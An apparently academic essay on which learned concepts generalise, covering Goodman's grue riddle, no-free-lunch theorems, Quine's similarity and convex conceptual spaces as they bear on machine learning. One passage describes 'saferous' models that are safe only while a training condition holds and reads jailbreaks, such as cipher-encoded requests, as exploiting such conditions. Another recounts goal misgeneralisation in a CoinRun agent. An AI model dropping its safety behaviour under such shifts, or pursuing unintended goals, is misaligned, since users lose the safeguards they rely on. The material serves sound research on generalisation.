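# Which learned concepts carry over to new situations: projectability, similarity and goal misgeneralisation

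## Why the same training data fit several concepts

Engineers train a machine-learning system by collecting examples, usually labelled with the right answers, and running an algorithm that adjusts a program until its answers match. They want the program to work on cases nobody has labelled yet, and how well it does depends on which concept it learned from the examples. A concept here is a rule that sorts cases into those it applies to and those it does not. Any finite set of examples fits many concepts, which give the same answers on that set but different answers elsewhere, so a program can match its trainers' intentions on every example and still have learned a concept they did not intend. Philosophers studied this problem before such programs existed, and they discuss it in terms of predicates, the expressions that state such rules.

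The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. It describes, roughly, which kinds of case occur and how often. The test distribution describes the same for the cases the system is given after training. A case is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training examples did, as when a system trained on daytime photographs is given photographs taken at night. A hypothesis is a candidate rule, a function that gives every possible case a label, and the hypothesis class is the set of candidates the learner can choose from. Usually several hypotheses in the class fit the training data perfectly. The learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of them over the others. The bias may lie in the design of the program, in the algorithm that adjusts it, or in an explicit preference for simple rules.

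### The red pixel

In the 1980s, computer scientists proved that a learner that fits enough random examples will, with high probability, be right about nearly all further examples from the same distribution. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out how limited this guarantee is. Suppose a neural network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. The guarantee does not extend to images whose top-left pixel is yellow.

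In this example, *x* is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and *y* is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The trainers want the network to compute *x*. Another function is *x* XOR *y*, where XOR ("exclusive or") returns 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. This function equals *x* as long as *y* stays at 0, but gives the opposite of *x* when *y* is 1.

| Animal in the image | Top-left pixel | Verdict of *x* | Verdict of *x* XOR *y* |
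|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red (all of training) | Cat | Cat |
| Dog | Red (all of training) | Dog | Dog |
| Cat | Yellow | Cat | Dog |
| Dog | Yellow | Dog | Cat |

Another million photographs with red pixels would not help, since both rules would fit all of them. The guarantee from the 1980s does not separate the rules either, because it holds for both, as each is perfect on the distribution the guarantee covers. A neural network can also represent the XOR rule nearly as easily as the intended one.

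Nobody seriously expects a practical image classifier to fail in this way, as Aaronson and colleagues themselves say. The hard part is explaining why it doesn't. One can fix the training distribution, the test distribution, the sample and the hypothesis class, and the outcome on yellow-pixel images will still depend on which hypotheses the algorithm favours by default. (Their own explanation turns on how few features a rule consults.)

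### Grue

The pixel example is a modern version of a puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman first raised in 1946 and set out at length in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Goodman invented the predicate "grue", which is defined using some future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is either examined before *t* and green, or not examined before *t* and blue.

Suppose that *t* has not yet arrived and that every emerald examined so far was green. Every one of those emeralds was also grue, since "green" and "grue" apply to the same things among those examined before *t*. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" therefore have exactly the same favourable instances and no unfavourable ones. But the first generalisation predicts that the next emerald a miner digs up after *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue, and everybody expects it to be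 green. Goodman called a predicate "projectible" (now more often "projectable") if its observed instances give good reason to expect it to hold of new cases. His riddle was to say what makes "green" projectable and "grue" not.

In this original form, no emerald ever changes colour. A grue emerald dug up after *t* was blue all along. Many later writers use a variant in which grue means green until a certain date and blue afterwards, so that the same stone changes colour. Aaronson and colleagues use this variant, with the date set at 1 January 2030. Goodman thought that basically the same riddle arises either way, but Chart (1997), in the note *The New Riddle of Induction*, warns that some solutions work only against the variant. The reply that stones do not change colour without a cause, for instance, is a fair answer to the variant but has no bearing on the original.

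Goodman argued that grue's definition mentions a date, and green's does not, only because we take "green" and "blue" as our basic colour words. He introduced a second predicate, "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as applying to things examined before *t* if they are grue and to other things if they are bleen. Green would seem contrived to them, as grue does to us, because its definition would mention a date.

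The red pixel example has the same structure. In a world where everything is either green or blue, let *x* record a thing's colour and *y* record whether someone examined it before *t*. Grue and bleen are then the two values of *x* XOR *y*. Applying XOR with *y* again gives back *x*, so a language that treats either colour or grue/bleen as basic needs *y* to define the other. An engineer could also build a hypothesis class in which "cat XOR pixel colour" is the short expression and "cat" the long one, and a learner biased towards short expressions would then pick the XOR rule.

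The extent of the symmetry between green and grue is open to dispute. It is exact in a toy world of emeralds, two colours and a date. In the actual world, a grue-speaker would also have to redefine terms for pigments, wavelengths and much of chemistry to match, and it is then unclear whether the two languages still describe different facts. Still, the symmetry is enough to rule out the easy answer that grue is defective just because of how we define it. Choosing between green and grue therefore requires something besides the evidence and the form of the definition, and Goodman proposed using a predicate's record of use in past predictions.

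The familiar predicate is not always the right one, either. Until 1962, chemists reasonably thought xenon was inert, because the samples they had tested had not reacted with anything. On 23 March 1962, Neil Bartlett got it to react with platinum hexafluoride. The earlier tests had fitted "inert", but they had fitted the odd-looking predicate "unreactive if tested before 23 March 1962, reactive if tested later" equally well. Nobody could have had a good reason to project the odd predicate before Bartlett's experiment.

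Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, apply the same construction to AI safety. Developers train a system on safe responses and expect it to respond safely once it is in use. For any condition *E* that holds throughout training but later stops holding, "saferous" can be defined as safe while *E* holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training set was also saferous, so the developers could equally be said to have trained the system to be saferous. *E* could be that the date is before some cutoff, or that requests arrive in ordinary prose and never in a cipher. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, the tricks users use to get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by finding a suitable *E*. This is an interpretation, and they report no experiment to test it. The argument shows that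 the training data are compatible with saferous behaviour, but how likely a given system is to have learned it depends on the system's inductive bias.

### No free lunch

When the number of possible cases is finite, one can count the rules that fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues take functions from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 like a clock face. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the sixteen unseen inputs could go to any of nineteen values, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit these examples. They split evenly among the nineteen possible outputs for 0.

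Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. The rival rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) fits just as well, because the product is zero at the three observed inputs, but it sends 0 to 9. The standard advice in learning theory is to choose from a small hypothesis class, since a large one will contain something that fits the data by luck. There are only 361 straight-line rules *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, including the first guess, but there are also only 361 rules of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀, including the rival. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built the second class around the rival, but they ask what, apart from the reader's own preferences, makes it more contrived than the first.

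The general results, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, go back to the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. They concern a learner's accuracy on cases outside its training set, averaged over every possible way of labelling the cases. When there are two labels, every learner averages exactly 50 per cent, the same as guessing, as Goldblum and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*.

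Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give a version that one can check by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each time, from the mornings before, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. For any given method, each history produces a different pattern of right and wrong predictions, so the eight histories produce all eight possible patterns. Every method therefore makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, half its predictions are wrong. A method that predicts more of the same does no better on average than one that predicts a change or one that always predicts "tasty".

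Scientists commonly choose between hypotheses by cross-validation, in which they hold back part of the data and keep the hypothesis that does best on that part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) argues that the theorems alone give no a priori reason to prefer this to keeping the hypothesis that does worst. He concludes that scientists' habit of keeping the best one must correspond to some bias about which target functions are likely.

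The weak point is the averaging, which gives every labelling the same weight even though the great majority of labellings have no pattern. Under that assumption, the labels a learner has seen carry no information about the labels it has not seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this comes close to assuming that learning is impossible, and they find no good reason to weight all labellings equally. Goldblum and colleagues similarly hold that what matters in practice is how well a learner's bias suits the mix of problems the world presents. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that all learning algorithms are equally good.

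Learners still need a bias, because another version of the no-free-lunch theorem, from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, involves no averaging over tasks. For every learner, there is a task on which it probably does badly and some other learner gets everything right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias. They add that many standard methods require the user to supply a hypothesis class along with the data. This makes the bias explicit, and one can prove that the method does well relative to the chosen class.

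A learner can use past success to choose a bias only if it already has a further bias. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by applying the same counting argument to a series of problems. If each past problem counts as a single data point, every possible next problem is equally compatible with the series so far. They apply the argument to evolution as well. If a population starts with every possible behaviour in equal numbers and selection removes those that fail, the survivors do no better than chance on a new challenge. So whenever a learner does better than chance on unseen cases, its success is partly due to a bias it did not get from the data.

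### Three ways a concept can fail in a new case

Sometimes a system never learns the intended concept and instead learns a proxy, a feature that coincides with the concept in training but can separate from it later. For example, image classifiers that should separate water birds from land birds often rely on whether there is water in the background. Ebtekar and colleagues ask whether this results from a flaw in the algorithm or whether the background rule is the best inference from the training photographs. If that rule is the best inference, improving the algorithm will not help, and the trainers have to supply information that the photographs lack.

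In other cases the system has learned the concept but acts on something else. The most natural way to compute the XOR rule, for example, requires the network to determine whether the image shows a cat before the colour of the pixel can flip the answer. A saferous language model might likewise distinguish safe responses from dangerous ones perfectly well. To correct the XOR network, developers would need to train it on images with yellow pixels or change whatever turns its knowledge into an answer. More training in telling cats from dogs would not help. Wrong answers can look much the same whether a system lacks the concept or has it but doesn't act on it, so distinguishing the two cases takes further tests or a look at the system's internals.

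A concept may also have no settled application in the new case. Before mechanical ventilators, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, and "dead" covered the loss of all three. A ventilator can keep a heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped working. Doctors and legislators had to decide whether such a patient was dead, because the earlier use of the word didn't settle it, and even a system that had learned the old concept perfectly would have had no correct answer to give.

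In systems that act, this problem takes the form of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The standard example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that was supposed to collect a coin. After experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran expertly to the end of the level. An agent whose skills collapse in a new setting is not an example of goal misgeneralisation.

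## Goodman's rule: prefer predicates with a record of use

Goodman never doubted that "green" is projectable and "grue" is not. In a July 1947 letter to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White, he wrote that he could not define projectability but could usually tell whether a predicate had it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, 2014). He wanted a definition that agreed with the judgements people already make. He gave one in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* and revised it in later editions after critics found cases it got wrong. It uses the evidence so far and the record of predictions people have made in the past.

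### The rules of projection

Goodman's rules apply to hypotheses of the form "All A's are B's". At any given time, such a hypothesis is supported if at least one A checked so far is a B, violated if at least one is not, and exhausted if every A has been checked. Only a hypothesis that is supported, unviolated and unexhausted is a candidate for projection. Projecting it means adopting it at that time and predicting that the unchecked A's are B's too. *Projection, Entrenchment, and Causation* (Bayne, 2017) stresses that a valid projection can still turn out false. For example, chemists before 1962 were entitled to project "inert" to all xenon, although the prediction was false.

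Many candidate hypotheses contradict one another, and Goodman chooses between them by how entrenched their predicates are. The more often people have projected hypotheses containing a predicate, the more entrenched it is, whether or not the predictions came true. Entrenchment belongs to the predicate's extension, the set of things it applies to, rather than to the word itself, so the French word *vert* is as well entrenched as "green".

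Two hypotheses conflict when neither follows from the other and they assign incompatible properties to the same thing. The better entrenched hypothesis then overrides the other, unless it conflicts with a third that is even better entrenched. A candidate is projectable if every candidate that conflicts with it is overridden.

Before *t*, every emerald anyone has checked is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are therefore both supported and unviolated, and both are unexhausted because miners will go on finding emeralds. They conflict over the emeralds that nobody examines before *t*. Both hypotheses are about emeralds, so we only need to compare "green" with "grue". People have used "green" in countless predictions about leaves, paint and unripe fruit, but they have hardly ever predicted anything with "grue" or any other predicate with the same extension.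 "All emeralds are green" therefore overrides "All emeralds are grue".

In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield gives an example in which "grue" should be preferred. An "emeraphire" is an emerald that someone observes before *t* or a sapphire that nobody observes before *t*. On the usual simplification that all sapphires are blue, "All emeraphires are grue" is true. It conflicts with "All emeraphires are green", which seems to override it because "green" is better entrenched than "grue". But "All emeraphires are green" also conflicts with "All sapphires are blue", since it predicts green sapphires, and "sapphire" is far better entrenched than "emeraphire". Under Goodman's proviso, a hypothesis with such a conflict cannot override another, so "All emeraphires are grue" is not rejected. Goodman's rules settle conflicts between particular hypotheses without banning any predicate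 outright.

A new predicate has no record of its own, so Goodman let it inherit standing from what he called a parent predicate. A parent applies to classes, including the class of things the new predicate describes. When a French chemist isolated gallium in 1875, nobody had made a prediction using the word "gallium". But chemists had often made predictions about chemical elements as classes, for instance that all samples of any one element melt at the same temperature. They could therefore measure the melting point of one sample and project it to all gallium. "Gallium if found before *t*, otherwise tin" has no parent with a comparable record. Goodman used inherited standing only to choose between predicates whose own records are about equal, so a good parent cannot outweigh a long history of use.

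Bayne believes the rule about shared extensions leads to an inconsistency. He defines "geen" as applying to things examined before *t* if they are green, and to all other things if they are green. It applies to exactly the things "green" applies to, so Goodman must count it as equally entrenched, although nobody has ever used it. Bayne finds it implausible that the two are equally projectable. The objection seems weak, because "geen" and "green" lead to the same prediction about every emerald, so projecting one in place of the other does no harm.

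### Restricting induction to qualitative predicates

The main rival proposal at the time, made by Rudolf Carnap in 1947 and defended by Richard Swinburne in 1968, was to give qualitative predicates a privileged place in induction. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, review the proposal and quote Swinburne's definition. A predicate is qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing how that thing is related in space or time to any particular object, event, time or place. "Green" is qualitative but "grue" is not, because to apply "grue" one has to know whether somebody examined the thing before *t*. Goodman had dismissed this approach because grue-speakers would find a date in the definition of "green". Swinburne thought this dismissal was hasty, and his definition does at least avoid Goodman's objection about wording, since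 it concerns what a person must know to apply a predicate.

The restriction is too strict, because many good inductions use predicates that are not qualitative. A pollster can estimate how many members of a group were born in France by questioning a random sample, even though "born in France" mentions a particular place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives an example from cosmology, where "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" can appear in good hypotheses.

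Swinburne tried to allow for such cases by giving qualitative predicates priority only when there is a conflict. Thorn and Schurz reply that there is always a conflict. Suppose 30 per cent of the pollster's sample were born in France. The pollster could define a predicate that applies to people in the sample if they were born in France and to everyone else if they were not. This predicate also applies to 30 per cent of the sample, but projecting it to the rest of the group implies that 70 per cent of them were born in France. Neither predicate is qualitative, so Swinburne's rule does not favour the ordinary one.

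The restriction is also too lax. Suppose a jeweller has examined three emeralds, all green, which weigh 2.0417, 3.1180 and 1.7734 grams. All three satisfy the predicate "weighs 2.0417 grams, or weighs 3.1180 grams, or weighs 1.7734 grams, or is blue". This predicate is qualitative, because it mentions no date, place or individual. But hardly any other emerald has one of those exact weights, so anyone who projects the predicate will expect nearly all other emeralds to be blue. Thorn and Schurz show that one can build such predicates in general by describing each member of the sample so precisely that nothing else fits, joining the descriptions with "or", and adding whatever one would like to predict.

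Their own approach is to ask which predicates give reliable predictions when the sampling is ideal. Every possible sample of a given size must be equally likely, and the things themselves must stay the same whichever of them are sampled. Suppose someone draws a hundred emeralds at random from a thousand green ones, and only those hundred are examined before *t*. All hundred are grue and none of the other nine hundred are, and the same would be true of any other hundred. The sample therefore always gives the wrong proportion of grue emeralds among the rest, but the right proportion of green ones. Under these conditions, Thorn and Schurz allow people to project even very contrived predicates, as long as whether a thing has the property does not depend on whether it is in the sample. They find that more natural properties give more reliable predictions when the sample is small.

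This explains a good deal without appealing to linguistic history. However, it relies on random sampling, which is missing when a trained system is applied to out-of-distribution cases.

### Quine's inborn sense of similarity

Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) connects the grue puzzle with Carl Hempel's puzzle about evidence. If each black raven supports "All ravens are black", then each green leaf, being neither black nor a raven, should support "All non-black things are non-ravens". The two claims are logically equivalent, so the leaf should also support "All ravens are black", which seems wrong. Quine answers that "raven" and "black" are projectable but "non-black" and "non-raven" are not, because the things that are not ravens do not form a kind.

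Quine held that a projectable predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things belong to a kind because they are similar. Two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one that are both grue. People have a sense of this similarity before they have words. They need it to learn words, since a child learning "yellow" must already find some things more alike than others. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, describes this as entrenchment in cognition, in contrast to Goodman's entrenchment in language.

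Quine thought natural selection had probably shaped this inborn sense, since animals whose expectations were usually wrong would have left fewer offspring. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that people's standards of similarity change as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces them with standards based on its theories. For example, a marsupial mouse looks more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but zoologists class it with the kangaroo. Quine doubted that colours would count as kinds in a finished science, although they are useful for finding fruit.

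Natural selection can explain why people's sense of similarity has worked so far, but it cannot show that this sense will keep working, because of the counting argument about evolution in the previous section. Quine did not claim that it could. He saw no need to justify induction before using science, and he was content to use biology to explain why our inductions tend to succeed.

Hatef examines whether science can identify the projectable predicates without circularity, since science itself relies on induction. Scientists sometimes generalise from very little evidence. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge on a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff based his rules about the composition of DNA on nine types of organism. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that such inferences are reliable when the population is uniform in the relevant respect, for example because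 all copper conducts electricity. But to know that a population is uniform in this way, scientists must already have picked out the right kinds.

Hatef's own solution is to rely on philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real. He admits that this works only if those arguments do not rest on induction. One of the best known is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. This is an inference to the best explanation, which may well depend on induction too. Quine's account is therefore better at explaining how people choose predicates than at justifying their choices.

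### How well entrenchment stands up

One objection to Goodman is that a predicate's past use is no evidence about the future. Goodman rejected the demand for a guarantee that inductions will succeed, because he thought nobody could give one. For him, the task was to say which inductions are valid. On his view, people justify an inference by showing that it follows their rules, and justify the rules by showing that they fit the inferences people accept on reflection. This is a fair reply if the aim is to describe good inductive practice, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to rely on a prediction in a new situation.

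A related worry is that entrenchment is only habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* interprets Goodman as seeing no difference in principle between the predicates people use and those they could have used. If a community had always made its predictions with "grue", his rules would entitle it to predict blue emeralds after *t*. Goodman accepted this relativism. He answered the suggestion that people have been suspiciously lucky to entrench the right predicates by saying that entrenchment made them right. His position is consistent, but that community and ours would disagree about the colour of the next emerald after *t*, and at most one of them could be correct.

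Corfield describes entrenchment as resting on the success of past projections, which would make a predicate's record real evidence. Goodman's definition doesn't require the projections to have succeeded. Astrologers have made predictions about people born under Leo for many centuries, and each prediction further entrenched "born under Leo", whether or not it came true. A failed prediction rules out the hypothesis behind it, but the predicate stays entrenched, and this can count in favour of the next hypothesis that uses it.

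Still, a word's presence in a language is some reason to generalise with it. Corfield imagines a remote island where people have observed thousands of "denkos", all of them both "hesty" and "heslin". "Hesty" is a word in the local language, while "heslin" is concocted from "hesty" and another word, "snublin". Most people would presumably be readier to believe that all denkos are hesty than that all are heslin, since the islanders are likely to have kept the word "hesty" because it was useful. Corfield suggests that vocabulary may therefore encode a huge amount of background knowledge.

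He also gives cases where knowledge of the subject overrules a predicate's record of use. Someone who has seen only green leaves this year, from May to July, will not project "green" to November. If the first twenty animals of a new species all have a bald patch in their fur, a zoologist will suspect a skin disease before concluding that baldness is a feature of the species. "Green" and "bald" are thoroughly entrenched and the observations are uniform, but knowledge about leaves and fur stops the projection. Goodman could say that this knowledge consists of other well-entrenched hypotheses, which override the bad ones. That is possible, but then projectability depends mostly on what people know about leaves, animals and minerals, and little on the number of past uses. Goodman later broadened his account. In a book with Catherine Elgin, he objected to "grue" because it cuts across familiar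 categories and would force awkward changes in scientific and everyday practice.

Goodman knew that a rule favouring old predicates might hold back science, which regularly needs new ones such as "radioactive". He replied that an unfamiliar word can be well entrenched if people have often made predictions with another word for the same things. A new predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a parent predicate, as "gallium" did. And lack of entrenchment matters only when predictions conflict, so a new predicate can build up a record if the predictions made with it don't contradict those made with established ones.

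These replies meet most of the objection. Even when an old hypothesis overrides a new one, a single observation that contradicts the old one rules it out. The remaining difficulty is that the rule always favours an old classification over a conflicting new one until an observation decides between them. Corfield mentions Thomas Kuhn's claim that words such as "mass" change their meaning in scientific revolutions. If Kuhn is right, it is also unclear which record such a word has after the change, because Goodman attached the record to the things a word applies to.

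### What could take the place of entrenchment in a trained system

Corfield wrote his chapter for a book on dataset shift, which occurs when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test data. A common special case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. Corfield observes that philosophers had not discussed these problems under those names, but that projecting a regularity to new times and places is covariate shift if time and place count as inputs. On that broad view, all learning faces the problem. Engineers usually avoid it by leaving time and place out of the data, which is already a judgement about what is projectable.

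Corfield describes a program that reads handwritten digits. The top-left pixel is dark in 80 per cent of the training images and in 20 per cent of the test images. If the pixel made no difference to the answer in training, engineers will ignore the change. They can do this with some confidence because the pixel was sometimes dark and sometimes light in training, whereas in the cat and dog example of the previous section it never varied. But their confidence also depends on knowing what pixels and digits are. If people were given the same numbers under meaningless labels, he says, they would be much less sure.

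He then asks what a good choice of variables must achieve. Let *f* be a function that turns each input into a simplified description, for instance by dropping a pixel. The simplified descriptions should be distributed similarly in training and test data. A function that gave every input the same description would meet this condition but be useless, so inputs that receive the same description should also have roughly the same probability of each label. Finally, something must limit which functions *f* the learner may consider.

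The cat and dog example shows why that limit matters. Suppose half the animals are cats in both the training set, where every top-left pixel is red, and the test set, where every one is yellow. A function that keeps the animal and drops the pixel colour meets the requirements on distribution and labels. So does a function that keeps only the value of "animal XOR pixel colour", because its two values are equally common in both sets and each goes with a single label in training. An engineer who has no labels for the yellow images cannot use these checks to tell the two functions apart, and has to rely on a prior preference for one of them.

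Corfield therefore suggests that the choice of input variables and the assumptions engineers build into learning algorithms may play the role of entrenched vocabulary. One of his examples, which date from the mid-2000s, is the assumption that a digit stays the same when someone shifts it slightly or thickens its lines. Engineers built this assumption in by adding altered copies of training images. Another example is programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, and are moved from the *Wall Street Journal* to medical journals. The vocabulary changes, but a word that comes after "a" and before "required by" is most likely a noun in both, so a program that relies on such contexts has a good chance of carrying over.

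He also expects a classifier to carry over better when it relies on the causes of the output, because changes in the other variables should then do less harm. This is closer to the realist view than to Goodman's. On the realist view, a predicate is projectable because it matches something in the structure of the world.

In all these cases, people who already know which variations matter supply the knowledge. Corfield sees this as a drawback because someone would have to supply it again for each new domain. He would prefer general-purpose algorithms that learn the relevant invariances themselves. Such an algorithm would still need some bias about which invariances to expect, by the counting argument of the previous section.

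## Gärdenfors's proposal: natural concepts as convex regions

Quine held that a projectable predicate applies to things that are similar, but he had no precise account of similarity. Peter Gärdenfors offered a geometrical one. In *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI* (1990), he traced the puzzles about induction to the habit of starting from a fixed language. Logic treats all predicates alike, so it gives no reason to favour "green" over "grue" or "raven" over "non-raven". Gärdenfors represented things as points in a space, with similar things close together, and proposed that a concept is fit for induction only if it covers a convex region of that space.

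### Dimensions, domains and betweenness

A conceptual space consists of quality dimensions, which are ways in which things can differ, such as weight, temperature, pitch or hue. Each dimension has a structure. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, treats time as a line of real numbers and weight as a half-line that starts at zero. Other dimensions, such as the sex of an animal, only sort things into classes. On this account, observing a thing means giving it a location in the space. The location carries more information than the sentence "this is red", because many shades are red.

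Psychologists call dimensions integral when they always come together. For example, nobody can see the hue of a surface without also seeing how bright and how saturated it is. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all other dimensions. Hue, saturation and brightness form the domain of colour. Weight lies outside it, since one can learn a stone's colour without learning its weight.

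A region is convex if, for any two points in it, every point between them is also in it. This requires only a fairly weak notion of betweenness for the dimensions concerned. For example, we can say that 20 degrees lies between 10 and 30 degrees without deciding how similar the three temperatures are. Gärdenfors proposes that a property is natural, and so usable in induction, only if it corresponds to a convex region of the underlying space. "Red or green" fails this test because yellow lies between red and green on the colour circle. Carnap's restriction to qualitative predicates would have allowed it, since the predicate mentions no date or place.

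Gärdenfors proposes convexity as a necessary condition and adds that it may not be sufficient. It clearly isn't sufficient, because, as Scholz (2024) points out in *Conceptual Spaces*, "non-black" covers a convex region of the colour domain, yet hardly anyone would call it a natural property. Convexity alone therefore does not solve Hempel's raven puzzle, in which "non-black" was one of the troublesome predicates.

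The evidence for the criterion comes mostly from perception. A vowel has a basic frequency and several higher ones, called formants, and the first two formants are generally enough to identify it. In 1961, the phoneticians Fairbanks and Grubb plotted American vowels on a plane, with one axis for each of these two formants. For each vowel, they marked the samples that the speakers approved of, those that 75 per cent of listeners identified correctly, and those that were most representative. Gärdenfors observes that these sets all form convex regions. Languages differ in how many vowels they have and where they draw the boundaries, but he conjectures that the regions are convex in every language.

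### From prototypes to convex regions

Much of the theoretical case for convexity rests on prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. People regard some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a chicken. Suppose people remember one prototype for each concept, as a point in the space, and assign every new case to the nearest prototype. This divides the space into one cell per concept, a pattern called a Voronoi tessellation.

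With ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the cells are always convex. Let *p* and *q* be two prototypes and *x* a new case. The case is at least as close to *p* as to *q* when |*x* − *p*|² ≤ |*x* − *q*|². When one multiplies this out, |*x*|² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2*x*·(*q* − *p*) ≤ |*q*|² − |*p*|².

No squares of *x* remain, so the boundary between *p* and *q* is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two dimensions. The points on *p*'s side of it form a half-space, which is convex. The cell of *p* consists of the points that lie on *p*'s side of the boundary with every rival prototype. If two points are in the cell, all the points between them are also on *p*'s side of each boundary, so the cell is convex too.

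The cancellation depends on the squares in Euclidean distance. City-block distance adds the differences on each dimension, like the length of a walk through a grid of streets. Many psychologists think it suits separable dimensions better. If one prototype is at (0, 0) and another is at (20, 10), the point (14, 0) is 14 blocks from the first and 16 from the second, and the point (4, 20) is 24 from the first and 26 from the second. Both points are therefore in the first prototype's cell. But the point halfway between them, (9, 10), is 19 blocks from the first prototype and 11 from the second, so the first prototype's cell is not convex.

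In *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, Hernández-Conde makes this a general objection. One can define a family of distances by raising the difference on each dimension to some power, adding the results and taking the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives city-block distance and a power of 2 gives Euclidean distance. He draws the cells of the same four prototypes for powers of 1, 1.7, 2 and 3, and they are all convex only when the power is 2. He included 1.7 because Handel and Imai found in 1972 that it best fitted people's classifications of stimuli with integral dimensions, the kind for which Gärdenfors relies on Euclidean distance.

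Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convex cells if some concepts count for more than others. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has met hundreds of dogs but only a few foxes, and so readily takes a doubtful animal for a dog. He models this by multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples the person has seen. Suppose the fox prototype is at 0 on a line and the dog prototype at 3, and the person has seen one fox and a great many dogs. Distances to the fox prototype then double, while distances to the dog prototype hardly change. Animals between about −3 and 1 count as foxes and animals on either side count as dogs, so the dog region has a gap in it and is not convex. Hernández-Conde gives no evidence that people weight concepts this way, and says psychologists would have to test it.

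He also argues that prototype theory supports only the weaker requirement that regions be star-shaped, meaning that each has a central point such that everything between that point and any member is also a member. To show that regions are star-shaped, let *P* be the prototype nearest to an object *O*, let *A* lie on the straight line between them, and let *Q* be any other prototype. The distance from *A* to *Q* is at least the distance from *O* to *Q* minus the distance from *O* to *A*. Since *Q* is no nearer to *O* than *P* is, this is at least the distance from *O* to *P* minus the distance from *O* to *A*, which is the distance from *A* to *P*. So *A* belongs to *P*'s region too. The argument also works for city-block distance.

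Gärdenfors has since replied that convexity is an empirical claim, which could turn out false, and that he never meant it to follow from the definition of a concept. This position is reasonable, but it means abandoning the geometrical argument as a general proof, so support for the claim depends on the evidence in each domain. That evidence is strong for colour words and much weaker elsewhere.

### Grue on a plane of hue and time

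Gärdenfors discussed the variant of grue that means green before a certain date and blue afterwards. We will use the start of 2030 as the date. Colour charts often give hue as an angle, with green at 120 degrees and blue at 240, so we can plot hue against time on a plane. Each point then represents the hue of a thing at a particular time.

A green thing in 2020 and a blue thing in 2040 are both grue. The point halfway between them has the year 2030 and a hue of 180 degrees, which is blue-green. Blue-green is neither green nor blue, so the point isn't grue and grue isn't convex. The point halfway between two green things is always green, so green passes the test.

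Grue would also fail Hernández-Conde's weaker test, so the dispute over convex and star-shaped regions makes no difference to this case. Grue consists of a patch of green before 2030 and a patch of blue afterwards, and the two don't touch because blue-green lies between them. Even a rule requiring only a single connected region would exclude it.

The choice of dimensions determines which concepts form convex regions. For example, we can define a new dimension, recoded hue, that equals ordinary hue before 2030 and ordinary hue minus 120 degrees from 2030 on.

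| Thing | Ordinary hue | Recoded hue |
|---|---|---|
| Green in 2020 | 120 | 120 |
| Blue in 2040 | 240 | 120 |
| Green in 2040 | 120 | 0 |
| Blue in 2030 | 240 | 120 |
| Blue-green in 2030 | 180 | 60 |

The green thing in 2020 and the blue thing in 2040 both have a recoded hue of 120, and so does the point halfway between them. In ordinary terms, that point is a blue thing in 2030, which is grue. Grue is now a straight band across the plane, so it is convex. Green is no longer convex, because a green thing in 2020 has a recoded hue of 120 and a green thing in 2040 has a recoded hue of 0, and the point halfway between them, with a recoded hue of 60 in 2030, is a blue-green thing.

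Goodman's grue problem, posed with unfamiliar words, can be restated with unfamiliar dimensions. Täljedal, in *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, quotes Gärdenfors's concession that one can easily construct a space in which grue is convex. Gärdenfors excluded such spaces because their dimensions are not natural. Täljedal replies that convexity is then not what rules out grue. He draws a complete recoded colour circle, in which grue lies between bleen and "yellet" (yellow before the date and violet after it). Every colour on this circle covers a convex sector and keeps the same neighbours throughout, so nothing in the drawing shows that this circle is the defective one.

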